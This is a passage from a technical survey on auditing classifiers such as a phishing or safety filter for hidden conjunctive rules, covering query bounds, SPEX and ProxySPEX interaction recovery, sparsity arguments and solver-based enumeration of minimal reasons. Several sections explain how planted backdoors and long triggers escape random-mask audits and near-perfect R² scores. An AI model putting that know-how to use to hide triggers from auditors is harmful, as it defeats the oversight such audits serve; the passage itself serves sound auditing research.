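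A limit on the size of the rules removes most of these checks. *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge* (Angluin and Chen, 2004) shows that about log n queries per rule are enough if every rule is a pair. Their 2006 paper extends this to m rules of exactly r features each. It compares the features to chemicals in a test tube, where a reaction is visible if at least one reactive group is present. With high probability, 2^(4r)·m queries, times a factor that grows slowly with n, find every rule. The passing messages then prove that the list is complete. The number of queries is proportional to the number of rules, but 2^(4r) is about a million for r = 5 and a trillion for r = 10, so the guarantee is useful mainly for short rules.

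Rules are much harder to find when they differ in size. Angluin and Chen report a lower bound of order (2m/r)^(r/2) queries when rules can have from two to r features, because pairs can hide a larger rule. Suppose 100 of the features form ten groups of ten, and the filter blocks any message with two features from the same group. These 450 two-feature rules are joined by one rule of ten features, one from each group, which leaves ten billion candidates. A message with two features from one group is uninformative because the filter blocks it anyway, and a message without such a pair contains at most one candidate. The auditor may therefore need ten billion queries. About 60 of the 62,000 random messages in the table would contain the hidden rule, but the filter would almost certainly have blocked all of them under a two-feature rule anyway.

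This masking depends on the filter returning only a decision. If it also returned its score, a second rule could raise that score further, and sparse Fourier methods use such information.

Knowing how the rules overlap also helps. *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs* (Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang, 2022) shows that a polynomial number of queries is enough when no two rules share a feature. The 40 non-overlapping pairs would then not require a trillion checks, because the auditor could exclude a third rule made from parts of two others without testing it. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (2016) gives an algorithm that matches the information-theoretic minimum when there are few rules and all of them are short. *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (2025) reduces the number of tests even when the auditor must fix them all in advance, provided that the rules are the same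 size and arise at random. An auditor usually can't check any of these conditions from outside.

### When the owner explains each decision

An owner who won't release a classifier's weights may still agree to explain individual decisions. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how many queries these explanations save on the narrower question of whether changing one chosen feature alone, such as sex in a credit model, ever changes the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the decision differs within more than a share ε of all such pairs, the auditor will find one with probability 1 − δ after testing on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/δ) pairs.

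The number of queries saved depends on the type of explanation. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that gets the opposite decision. For a linear classifier, the step from the input to its counterfactual is parallel to the list of weights, so a single query shows whether the feature's weight is zero. An anchor is a box around the input in which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, anchors don't help, because the box can extend away from the boundary the auditor is trying to locate. In an experiment on Adult Income, a dataset for predicting who has a high income, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half.

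For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of conditions that led to the decision. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree, but Yadav and colleagues needed far fewer on average. A credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes took an average of 54 queries, compared with 905 for random testing. An Adult Income tree with 1,158 nodes took an average of 10, compared with 160 for random testing.

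These audits stop once the chosen feature is found, so their low averages don't apply to listing every conjunction. But each path is a conjunction, and an auditor could collect them all, and so describe the whole tree, with roughly as many queries as the tree has nodes. Counterfactuals can also reveal conjunctions. For an empty message from an unknown sender, the phishing filter's nearest blocked message contains either a bank's name and a password request, or a link and a deadline. One answer therefore gives the auditor a whole rule but doesn't show that another exists.

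The auditor also has to trust the owner. Yadav and colleagues point out that if all the labels and explanations come from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this. Checking that a counterfactual is the nearest one can also be computationally hard.

### Are real rules short?

The case for short rules comes mainly from software testing. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have long promoted t-way testing, based on the finding that most failures involve only a few factors. Khadka and colleagues, some of whom are NIST researchers, argue that many factors may affect a program's overall behaviour, but individual faults come from interactions between only a few of them.

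This is plausible for programs, because people write the conditions and seldom put ten clauses in one. It is less clear why it should hold for a trained classifier, which can add up thousands of small contributions. For example, a filter that blocks any message with more than 900 of 1,000 possible features is a simple linear rule, but a conjunction needs at least 901 features to guarantee a block. Random messages have about 500 features each, so the filter would pass almost all of them.

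Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction*, tested the idea on three datasets (Adult Income, Mushroom and Breast Cancer) with logistic regression, XGBoost (boosted trees) and support vector machines. They ranked features by SHAP values, which estimate each feature's Shapley value, then searched greedily for a minimal subset that determined the prediction. Most predictions depended on only a subset of the features.

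This is weak evidence about interactions. Logistic regression has no interactions on the log-odds scale, so a small subset in that model shows only that a few weights dominate. The SHAP ranking gives each feature a single number, so a feature that matters only in a rare combination can rank low. A result about most predictions on a dataset also leaves out the unusual inputs that matter most in an audit.

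The group's 2026 paper reports a similar test. In Adult Income, the top 4 of 14 features were enough to predict 7,948 of 9,769 test cases correctly, or 81.4%. In a credit-default dataset, the top 4 of 23 features gave 80.4%. About a fifth of the cases in each dataset were still predicted incorrectly, and always guessing the more common class would be right about 76% of the time on Adult Income and 78% on the credit data. The model under test was a decision tree, but Khadka and colleagues ranked the features with a logistic regression and then retrained the tree on the selected ones. They showed that a simpler tree can predict about as well, which doesn't establish that the original tree used only short rules.

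An example from NIST's own work shows why ranking features one at a time is risky. In *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI*, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) adapt a method for locating software faults. The method lists the combinations present in failing tests and removes those that also occur in passing tests. They apply it to a database of animals with 16 features each, to explain why a tortoise counts as a reptile. No single feature or pair sets the tortoise apart from the non-reptiles, but several triples do, such as non-aquatic, toothless and four-legged. The three strongest single features are four legs, no teeth and being the size of a cat, but many non-reptiles have all three. An auditor who tested only combinations of those three features would have missed every triple that distinguishes the tortoise.

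None of this evidence concerns a classifier whose trainer wanted to deceive the auditor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier behaviour that no efficient audit will detect.

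## How well do current methods recover interactions from real models?

A classifier's scores give an auditor more information than its decisions do. Researchers have used scores to recover interactions from language models on inputs of more than a thousand words, which are far too long to search combination by combination. They usually judge the results by average accuracy, which is a weak test of a method's ability to find rare triggers.

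### Three earlier methods

Sumanta Basu, Karl Kumbier, James Brown and Bin Yu introduced iterative random forests in 2018. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which makes a prediction by following a path of conditions. The method trains a forest, gives the most useful features a higher chance of selection in the next forest, and repeats this several times. It then looks for sets of features that often share a path, and keeps those that recur when it resamples the data. These sets describe the forest, so an auditor of someone else's filter would have to train the forest on that filter's outputs and hope that the two behave alike.

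Tsang (2020), in *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, describes two methods that examine the model itself. One of them, Neural Interaction Detection, needs white-box access because it looks for units in a network's first hidden layer that give large weights to several features. It ranks each set of features by those weights and by the strength of the paths from the unit to the output. On synthetic tests it found higher-order interactions almost as well as the best existing method and ran orders of magnitude faster. But large weights only suggest an interaction, and the method can miss interactions that form in later layers. If two first-layer units each depend on one feature and a second-layer unit computes their AND, the method misses the interaction because no first-layer unit combines the features.

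Archipelago needs only black-box access. It compares a message with a neutral baseline and computes the four-part difference Δij for each pair of features, once with all the other features present and once with all of them absent. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. For n features this takes n² + n + 2 queries, or about a million for 1,000 features.

Two contexts are enough to detect a conjunction of any length if the message contains all its features and no other rule applies. Detection is harder when more than one rule applies. Suppose a filter blocks on x1x2x3 or on x4x5x6, and the message has all six features. Each pair within a rule has a difference of zero in both contexts, because the pair alone can't trigger a block, and when the other four features are present, the other rule blocks the message anyway. A pair with one feature from each rule does show a difference,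 since only removing both features lets the message through. The auditor would therefore get one group of six features instead of two rules of three.

### How SPEX works

SPEX, which Kang, Butler and colleagues published in 2025, estimates the large Fourier coefficients of a model's score over masked versions of one message. It never lists the possible interactions. The procedure has four steps:

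1. **Choose the masks.** Give each feature a random code of b bits. For each of the 2^b possible bit patterns, build a mask that keeps a feature if its code shares an odd number of 1s with the pattern, and hides it otherwise. With b = 8 there are 256 masks. Record the model's score on each.
2. **Let the coefficients collapse.** A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 numbers, or bins. Each bin holds the sum of a huge number of the original coefficients, an effect that engineers call aliasing and normally try to avoid. With 1,000 features, 2^992 coefficients fall into each bin. If nearly all of them are close to zero, many bins contain only one that matters.
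3. **Identify the features behind a bin.** Query the 256 masks again after switching a chosen group of features, so that hidden ones become visible and visible ones hidden. This reverses a coefficient's sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched features. Several such rounds produce a sequence of signs that works as a signature of the set. The groups come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, so a standard decoding algorithm can identify the set even if noise has reversed some signs.
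4. **Subtract and repeat.** Carry out the first three steps with C different assignments of random codes. Whenever decoding identifies a coefficient, subtract it from its bin under every assignment. A bin that held two large coefficients may now hold one, which makes it decodable. This exchange between bins and coefficients, called message passing, continues until no more bins can yield a coefficient.

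SPEX needs about C·2^b·t·log₂ n model calls for n features, where t sets how many errors the code can correct. Kang, Butler and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, which takes 43,008 calls for 1,000 features. At a thousand calls a second, SPEX would finish in 43 seconds, while an exhaustive search over sets of five features would take about 260 years.

This comparison favors SPEX, because about 1,060 random tests are enough to cover every set of five. SPEX uses 40 times as many because it has to measure the size of each interaction while many others also affect the score.

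The choice of t = 5 also limits what SPEX can find. Kang, Butler and colleagues prove that basic decoding identifies the correct set if the number of features in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. A set of five features is therefore guaranteed to be identified only if every sign is right, and a set of six has no guarantee. They chose 5 because most of the interactions they saw had fewer than five features. An auditor could set t = 20 with about four times the computation, but this would help little with an AND of 20 features, which has about a million Fourier coefficients of about one millionth each.

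The Möbius expansion would represent that AND as a single term. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues had earlier designed a similar algorithm for Möbius coefficients. Its masks are based on group testing, the technique of testing pooled blood samples to find a few infected people. The algorithm needs on the order of K·t·log n queries to recover K conjunctions of at most t features, if the conjunctions are scattered at random among the possible sets. According to Kang, Butler and colleagues, noise makes the algorithm fail in practice.

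### What SPEX recovered

Kang, Butler and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. Sentiment contains 160 film reviews, with words as features, and the model is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to recognise positive reviews. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as features. DROP contains questions that involve counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, with words as features. For HotpotQA and DROP, they ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 examples from each and measured how readily the model reproduced its original answer.

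Accuracy here is R², the share of the variation in the model's score that the recovered coefficients predict over 10,000 random masks of each input. The baseline is the better of LIME and Banzhaf values, two methods that give each feature a single weight.

| Dataset | Input length | SPEX R² | Best one-feature R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Sentiment | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
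| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Interactions matter to these models, and SPEX captures some of them with few terms, keeping an average of 82 coefficients for reviews of more than 1,000 words. Its advantage over methods that list every small interaction is more its ability to handle long inputs than its accuracy. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, a fit with all interactions up to order three reached 0.72 and SPEX reached 0.67, but such a fit soon becomes impractical as inputs grow.

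For long inputs, an R² of 0.71 means that the surrogate, the simplified model built from the recovered coefficients, leaves 29% of the variation unexplained. An AND of three features that raises the score by one standard deviation accounts for only about 11% of the variation, so the unexplained part could include short conjunctions as well as long ones.

HotpotQA also allows a comparison with human judgment, because annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. At every number of masks tried, SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched these annotations better than the ten strongest from either of the two third-order indices it was compared with. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. These results are encouraging, but the comparison measures the share of marked sentences within the interactions found,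 so it doesn't penalise a method for missing interactions, which would be an auditor's main worry.

A more direct check is to act on an explanation and see whether the model responds as expected. Kang, Butler and colleagues did something close to this with an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley heads away from the people on the track. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX showed that many words in the last sentence, a harmless remark about stretching, made the right answer less likely. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

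### ProxySPEX and its saving in model calls

Making tens of thousands of calls for one input takes a lot of compute if the model is large. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many calls as SPEX for an equally accurate surrogate. For 100 features, SPEX takes about 20,000 calls, so ProxySPEX would take about 2,000.

The method queries the model on random masks and trains boosted trees to predict the scores. Boosted trees are a sequence of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. An exact formula converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 of them retain nearly all of the accuracy. Trees are suitable because they build combinations one feature at a time, and Butler and colleagues found that large interactions in language models usually come with large interactions among their subsets. For the strongest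 coefficients in sentiment and image-captioning examples, more than 80% of the subsets with one feature removed were also among the strongest.

ProxySPEX was tested on Sentiment, HotpotQA, DROP and MS-COCO, a set of captioned images. Inputs ranged from 60 image patches and words to 512 words. Its R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a one-feature model, depending on the number of calls. With the same limited number of calls, SPEX was often no better than the one-feature model. Total running time fell about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for the captioning model, a smaller reduction than in the number of calls.

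The evidence doesn't show that this hierarchy lets an auditor find every long trigger through shorter ones. An AND's Fourier coefficients are all the same size, so it counts as perfectly hierarchical even if the classifier ignores every incomplete combination. With 20 features, each coefficient is tiny, so the shorter terms are weak clues to the full trigger. ProxySPEX also has trouble with interactions that lack this structure. Butler and colleagues showed this with an artificial function made of ten parities, each on five features, with no lower-order terms.

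### Do networks contain only a few interactions?

Both methods depend on sparsity, meaning that a few coefficients account for most of the score. The most ambitious argument for sparsity comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a network has few sizeable Möbius coefficients on a given input under three conditions:

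- No interaction involves more than M features.
- The average score rises, or at least doesn't fall, as more features become visible.
- The average score does not fall too steeply as features disappear. If m′ of m visible features remain, it must keep at least (m′/m)^p of its value, for some constant p.

The number of sizeable interactions of each order then grows roughly as n^p, where n is the number of features, as long as positive and negative interactions don't nearly cancel. Ren and colleagues estimated p at between 0.9 and 1.5 for three language models, so this number grows far more slowly than the number of possible interactions, 2^n. They tested the result on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each as features. Of the 1,024 possible interactions, an average of 29 to 51 were at least 5% as strong as the largest. The theoretical limit averaged 184 to 293. The second condition held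 for 85% to 90% of sentences, and the others had more interactions, 43 to 80 on average.

The first condition assumes that the network has no very long ANDs, which are the case that matters most here. Ren and colleagues defend it by arguing that an AND of 100 inputs would be an overfitted pattern that networks don't commonly learn. That is plausible for ordinary training, but not when someone deliberately plants a long trigger. The second condition doesn't exclude such a trigger, because if an AND raises the score, its average effect can only grow as more features become visible, however long it is.

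The group's own papers describe several other limits. Ren and colleagues list functions that aren't sparse, including parity, periodic functions, and any score with random noise. A long OR is another exception because it breaks up into many ANDs, so later work adds OR terms to the expansion. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) shows that an OR is equivalent to an AND if visible and hidden features swap roles. However, *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) states that there was still no proof of sparsity for ANDs and ORs together. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) also notes that no theory guarantees that a set with a large effect is a meaningful concept.

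In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) address the combined case. They drop the limit on order and require only that the average score rise smoothly as more features become visible. Across image classifiers, language models and a classifier of 3D shapes, they found an average of 10 to 79 sizeable interactions per input, depending on the model. The 100 strongest interactions reproduced the scores over all masks with an R² of 0.997.

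This sparsity is partly due to the fitting method. For ten features there are about 2,000 possible AND and OR terms but only 1,024 masked scores, so many different sets of terms match the scores. Zhang and colleagues choose one by minimising the total size of the terms, which favours short lists. Describing 1,024 scores with 100 terms is still compression, but it doesn't show that the network computes those particular terms. Zhang and colleagues accept that ANDs and ORs are not the only possible representation.

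The experiments also provide little evidence about longer inputs, because the researchers chose about ten words, phrases or image regions as features. If a three-way interaction includes a word they didn't choose, and that word stays visible throughout, the analysis will identify the interaction as a pair.

A short list of interactions for each input can still add up to a long list for the classifier, which is a bigger problem for an auditor. Zhang and colleagues measured how far inputs of the same kind share interactions. The 100 most common interactions covered 83% of the sizeable ones in photographs of people wearing glasses and 69% in 3D models of motorbikes. The remaining 17% and 31% fell outside those 100, even though each input had only nine features.

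Longer interactions also seem to be more specific to one model. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset. The second copy shared more than 70% of the first copy's single-feature effects, but only about a third of its sixth-order effects. An auditor therefore can't rely on a similar model to find the long conjunctions in the model being audited.

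### R² can be nearly perfect when a trigger is missing

R² is based on variance, which makes rare triggers look unimportant. If an AND of k features adds 1 to the score, its variance over random masks is

2^−k · (1 − 2^−k)

For k = 20 this is about one millionth. The next table assumes that the rest of the score has variance 1 and doesn't depend on the AND. It shows the R² of a surrogate that predicts everything else perfectly but misses the AND, and the chance that a test with 10,000 random masks includes at least one where the AND is active.

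| Features in the AND | Variance of the AND | R² without it | Chance that the test includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.97 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.999 | almost 100% |
| 15 | 0.000031 | 0.99997 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.999999 | 1% |

A stronger trigger is hardly any easier to notice. If the AND of 20 features adds 10 to the log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 0.7% to 99.3%, the true R² is still 0.9999, and the measured R² would be exactly 1 in 99 tests out of 100. SPEX's own 43,008 masks would have about a 4% chance of activating the AND at least once, and a single odd score among so many would look like noise.

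This happens because random masks hide about half of every message. In a 1,000-word message, nearly all masks keep between 450 and 550 words, so R² reflects the model's behavior on messages missing about half their words, which are very unlike the original.

If the message contains the whole trigger, the auditor can easily find the error by comparing the surrogate's prediction with the model's score on the unmasked message, where the missing 10 would be obvious. Removing one feature at a time, which takes 1,000 more calls, then identifies all 20 features if no other rule has the same effect. The auditor can also hide fewer features. If each mask keeps 95% of them, an AND of 20 is active in 36% of masks. But such masks seldom disable a second rule that is already causing a block, so the auditor would need a range of masking rates to detect both rules.

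Masking can reveal a trigger only if the message contains all of it. An auditor could analyse more messages, but at SPEX's settings, 10,000 messages of 1,000 words each would take about 430 million model calls, or five days at a thousand calls a second. That is feasible for a small safety filter, though neither the SPEX nor the ProxySPEX experiments included one. The audit would produce 10,000 lists of interactions, each specific to one message, and would guarantee nothing about messages it hadn't analysed.

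Butler and colleagues show how to find a surrogate's highest or lowest value over all 2^n masks using integer programming, a standard form of exact optimisation. The masks that produce these values are good candidates for testing on the real model. However, to turn the surrogate's lowest score into a proven limit for the model, the auditor would need to know the largest possible difference between their scores, and R² constrains only the average squared difference.

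## Can the minimal reasons for a decision be listed exactly?

Masking methods estimate interactions from a sample of scores, so they don't detect a trigger that the sample misses. An auditor with white-box access can avoid sampling by writing the classifier as logical or numerical constraints and giving them to a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exists. Because such a proof covers every input, the auditor can find the exact reasons for a small model's decision, although there may be too many to list in full.

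### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Suppose the phishing filter blocks a message that names a bank, asks for a password, has a link, sets a deadline and comes from an unknown sender, so x1 to x4 are 1 and x5 is 0. This decision has two minimal sufficient reasons, {x1, x2} and {x3, x4, x5}, where each feature stands for its value in this message. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, so a minimal reason need not be the shortest one, and here the second is longer than the first.

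A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features whose change can flip the decision while the others keep their values. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives this definition alongside the one for sufficient reasons. To get this message through, a sender has to break both rules, so each contrastive reason takes one feature from each:

{x1, x3}, {x1, x4}, {x1, x5}, {x2, x3}, {x2, x4}, {x2, x5}

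Either list determines the other, because the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and vice versa. A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one member of each set in the family.

This holds because, when some features are fixed and the rest can vary, the decision can flip exactly when the free features contain a whole contrastive reason. The fixed features are therefore sufficient if they include a member of every contrastive reason, and not otherwise. In the example, a set without x1 needs x3, x4 and x5 to hit the first three pairs, and a set without x2 needs them to hit the last three, so the only minimal hitting sets are {x1, x2} and {x3, x4, x5}. The same argument works in the other direction, with the roles of sufficient and contrastive reasons exchanged. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* traces the result to Raymond Reiter's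 work on hitting sets.

Because of this duality, a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, so either list shows which features matter to the decision. A feature that can flip the decision on its own must be in every sufficient reason. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that finding the contrastive reasons and then their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for the shortest sufficient reason.

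### Finding one reason, then all of them

The standard way to find one sufficient reason is deletion:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the message.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver for an input that matches the remaining fixed features but gets a different decision.
3. If the solver proves that there is no such input, leave the feature free. If it finds one, fix the feature again.
4. Go on to the next feature until each has had a turn.

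This takes one solver call per feature. For the phishing message, working from x1 to x5 gives {x3, x4, x5}, while working from x5 to x1 gives {x1, x2}. The order therefore determines which correct reason a single run finds, and the run does not reveal whether others exist.

To find them all, the auditor has to keep track of which sets of features are still undecided. MARCO, which Liffiton, Previti, Malik and Marques-Silva published in 2016 for a closely related problem about contradictory constraints, does this as follows:

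1. Pick any set of features that the results so far leave undecided, and ask the solver whether it is sufficient.
2. If it is, shrink it by deletion to a minimal sufficient reason. Every larger set that contains this reason is also sufficient, so rule those sets out.
3. If it isn't, add features for as long as the set stays insufficient. The features left outside form a contrastive reason. From now on, consider only sets that contain at least one of them.
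4. Stop when no undecided set remains.

Each round produces one new reason of either kind, so the phishing message takes eight rounds. When the algorithm stops, both lists are provably complete for that message.

As with black-box queries, proving that the list is complete can take far more computation than finding the reasons. For the filter with 20 non-overlapping pairs, a message that has all 40 features has 20 sufficient reasons but about a million contrastive ones, because each contrastive reason must break every rule. If MARCO always picks the largest undecided set, it finds the 20 sufficient reasons in the first 20 rounds, then needs about a million more rounds to prove that there are no others.

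If the filter is monotone, the auditor can check whether the list is complete with a single solver call, which searches for a blocked message that contains none of the 20 pairs. If the list were missing a minimal reason, a message with exactly that reason's features would be blocked and contain none of the pairs. The list is therefore complete if the solver proves that no such message exists.

### From one decision to the whole classifier

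Each sufficient reason for blocking a message is a prime implicant of the classifier that the message satisfies. If the same phishing message came from a known sender, the link-and-deadline rule would no longer apply, and {x1, x2} would be the only reason. A complete account of the classifier therefore has to draw on many messages.

The solver can choose the messages because it can answer equivalence queries, which a black-box auditor has no way to get answered. The auditor asks the solver for a blocked message that the list doesn't cover, extracts a new reason from it by deletion, and repeats this until the solver proves that no such message remains. Every blocked message then contains at least one conjunction on the list, and any message that contains a listed conjunction is blocked. For the phishing filter, this process takes two messages and one final proof.

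A list can cover the whole blocked region and still omit some prime implicants. Suppose the filter applied its bank-and-password rule only to known senders and its link-and-deadline rule only to unknown ones:

(x1 and x2 and x5) or (x3 and x4 and not x5)

A message with all four of the first features would then be blocked whoever sent it, so x1x2x3x4 is a third prime implicant. The two written rules already cover all such messages, so the loop may stop without finding the third implicant. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know which messages the filter blocks, but an auditor checking the claim that the sender always matters would need the missing conjunction.

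Passing messages have prime implicants too, and the original phishing filter has six of them, including "no bank's name and no link". Each contradicts both blocking rules, and the two lists are again related by hitting sets, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* explains. The passing list may be more important for a safety filter, because each entry is a combination that gets a message through whatever else the message contains.

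### How long the list can be

Two rules can have at most three prime implicants, as in the earlier example. Chandra and Markowsky (1978) proved in *On the Number of Prime Implicants* that an OR of k conjunctions has at most 2^k prime implicants and that some have 2^(k/2). The exact maximum is now known to be 2^k − 1, so twenty rules could have up to about a million prime implicants.

For n yes/no features there are 3^n possible conjunctions, since each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored. Chandra and Markowsky showed that the number of prime implicants is at most of order 3^n/√n and that some functions have on the order of 3^n/n. Chukhrov (2022) notes in *Properties of Boolean functions with the extremal number of prime implicants* that the two bounds still differ by a factor of about √n.

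The functions that reach the lower figure can be very simple. *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (2014) describes one as the OR of all conjunctions that require a third of the features and forbid another third. With 30 features, this is a filter that blocks any message with 10 to 20 of them, a rule that two linear conditions describe completely. It has 30!/(10!)³ prime implicants, or about 5.5 trillion, which is roughly 5,000 times the number of possible messages. A message with 15 of the features has about nine million minimal sufficient reasons. Just covering the blocked region takes at least 30 million conjunctions, because each one covers only a single message with exactly 10 features.

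### Compiling the classifier

An auditor can use a list without writing it out. In 2018 Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed compiling Bayesian network classifiers, which decide from probabilities, into decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests the features in a fixed order and merges identical parts. The phishing filter needs only five tests, one per feature. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient then takes time proportional to the diagram's size. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) cites later work that compiled binary neural networks in the same way.

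The diagram may be enormous, and its size depends on the order of the questions. For the filter with 20 separate pairs, putting the questions about the two members of each pair together gives a diagram with 40 questions. Putting one member of every pair first gives about two million, because the diagram then needs a separate branch for every combination of those 20 features that could be present.

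A diagram can also store the prime implicants. *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* (Liem and Dubslaff, 2026) builds on an algorithm by Coudert and Madre that splits a function on one feature at a time. Let f0 be the function when x1 is absent and f1 the function when x1 is present. The prime implicants that don't include x1 are those of the conjunction of f0 and f1. Those that require x1 come from the prime implicants of f1 that aren't in that first group, and those that forbid x1 come from f0 in the same way.

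For the phishing filter, f0 is the link-and-deadline rule alone, and f1 is "x2 or the link-and-deadline rule". Both are true exactly when the link-and-deadline rule is true, so that rule is the filter's only prime implicant without x1. Removing it from the prime implicants of f1 leaves x2, which gives x1x2. f0 has no other prime implicants, so it adds nothing more to the list.

The algorithm records the result in a second diagram, whose nodes test whether a conjunction mentions each feature and, if so, whether the feature must be present or absent. For the filter that blocks when between 10 and 20 of 30 features are present, this diagram only has to track how many features the conjunction has required and forbidden so far. It represents all 5.5 trillion prime implicants with fewer than 8,000 nodes. An auditor could count the prime implicants or check whether a particular conjunction is among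 them, but could not read them all.

### Which models are hard to explain

How much work the solver faces depends on the type of model. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare single models with ensembles, in which several models vote. The table combines their new results with earlier ones, using these standard classes of difficulty:

- P: an algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in the size of the model.
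- NP-complete: a "yes" is easy to check once somebody supplies the evidence, but no known method always finds it quickly.
- coNP-complete: the same holds for a "no", where the evidence is a counterexample.
- Σ₂ᵖ-complete: even checking a proposed "yes" is a coNP problem.
- #P-complete: the task is to count solutions, which researchers believe is harder still.

| Question about one decision | Linear model | Decision tree | Ensemble or neural network |
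|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a contrastive reason of at most d features? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most d features? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What share of completions keeps the decision? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

In a decision tree, contrastive reasons are easier to list than sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute all the contrastive reasons in polynomial time. For each leaf with the opposite decision, the method collects the features on its path that don't match the message, then keeps only the minimal sets. A tree for the phishing filter can check for the bank and the password first and, unless both are present, go on to check the link, the deadline and the sender. It has six passing leaves, which give the six contrastive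 reasons for the message above. There are never more contrastive reasons than leaves, but turning them into sufficient reasons requires finding hitting sets, and there can be exponentially many of those.

An ensemble of just two linear rules can be hard to audit. Suppose a filter passes a message only if its feature weights add up to at least a million and at most a million. Each condition is linear, but checking whether any message can pass means finding weights that sum to exactly a million. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use it to prove that the first two questions in the table are hard for ensembles of two linear models. For the shortest sufficient reason, they prove the full Σ₂ᵖ difficulty with five linear models. The subset-sum difficulty depends on large weights, however. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in the 10-to-20 filter,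 an auditor can tabulate every total the features can produce.

Decision trees are easier to audit, provided there are few of them. If an ensemble has k trees with m leaves each, an auditor can check all m^k ways of choosing one leaf per tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which is easy to check, but a hundred trees with eight leaves each give about 10^90. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. The problems stay hard even when each model in the ensemble is limited to a small fixed size.

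An auditor who will accept any minimal sufficient reason avoids the hardest problem in the table. Deletion requires answering only the first question, once per feature. For a neural network, each answer still means solving a coNP problem, but worst-case results don't predict how long a solver will take on a particular trained network.

### How far exact methods have been run

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) speeds up deletion for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Before calling the solver, the method computes a rough range of values for every neuron. If these ranges prove that the decision can't change, the method frees the feature without calling the solver. Otherwise, it uses the ranges to simplify the solver's problem. The largest inputs tested were 784-pixel MNIST images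 of handwritten digits.

Kar and colleagues used the same images with spiking networks, whose neurons emit all-or-none pulses over a series of time steps. The weights were limited to 0 and 1, or to −1, 0 and 1 in other versions, which makes the network easy to write as logic. The table gives average times for finding one sufficient reason.

| Study | Network | Features | Time for one reason |
|---|---|---|---|
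| Gomes and colleagues | 6 layers of 12 neurons | 64 | 2 seconds |
| Gomes and colleagues | 6 layers of 8 neurons | 784 | 2 minutes |
| Kar and colleagues | 8 to 32 hidden neurons, three digits | 784 | 3 to 8 minutes |
| Kar and colleagues | 32 to 128 hidden neurons, ten digits | 784 | 16 to 60 minutes |

Even for these tiny networks, the time needed depends heavily on how an auditor encodes the problem. With a pure true-or-false encoding, Kar and colleagues needed 6 to 11 hours per reason for the three-digit networks. Encoding the neurons' sums as integer arithmetic cut this to minutes. Larger networks don't always take longer. Among the ten-digit networks, the one with 128 hidden neurons was the fastest and the one with 32 was the slowest.

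Gomes and colleagues cut the time per MNIST image from about 460 seconds to 126 for their largest network, but their method was slower than the original on the smallest networks. Nearly all of the remaining time was spent outside the solver, so a better implementation might be much faster.

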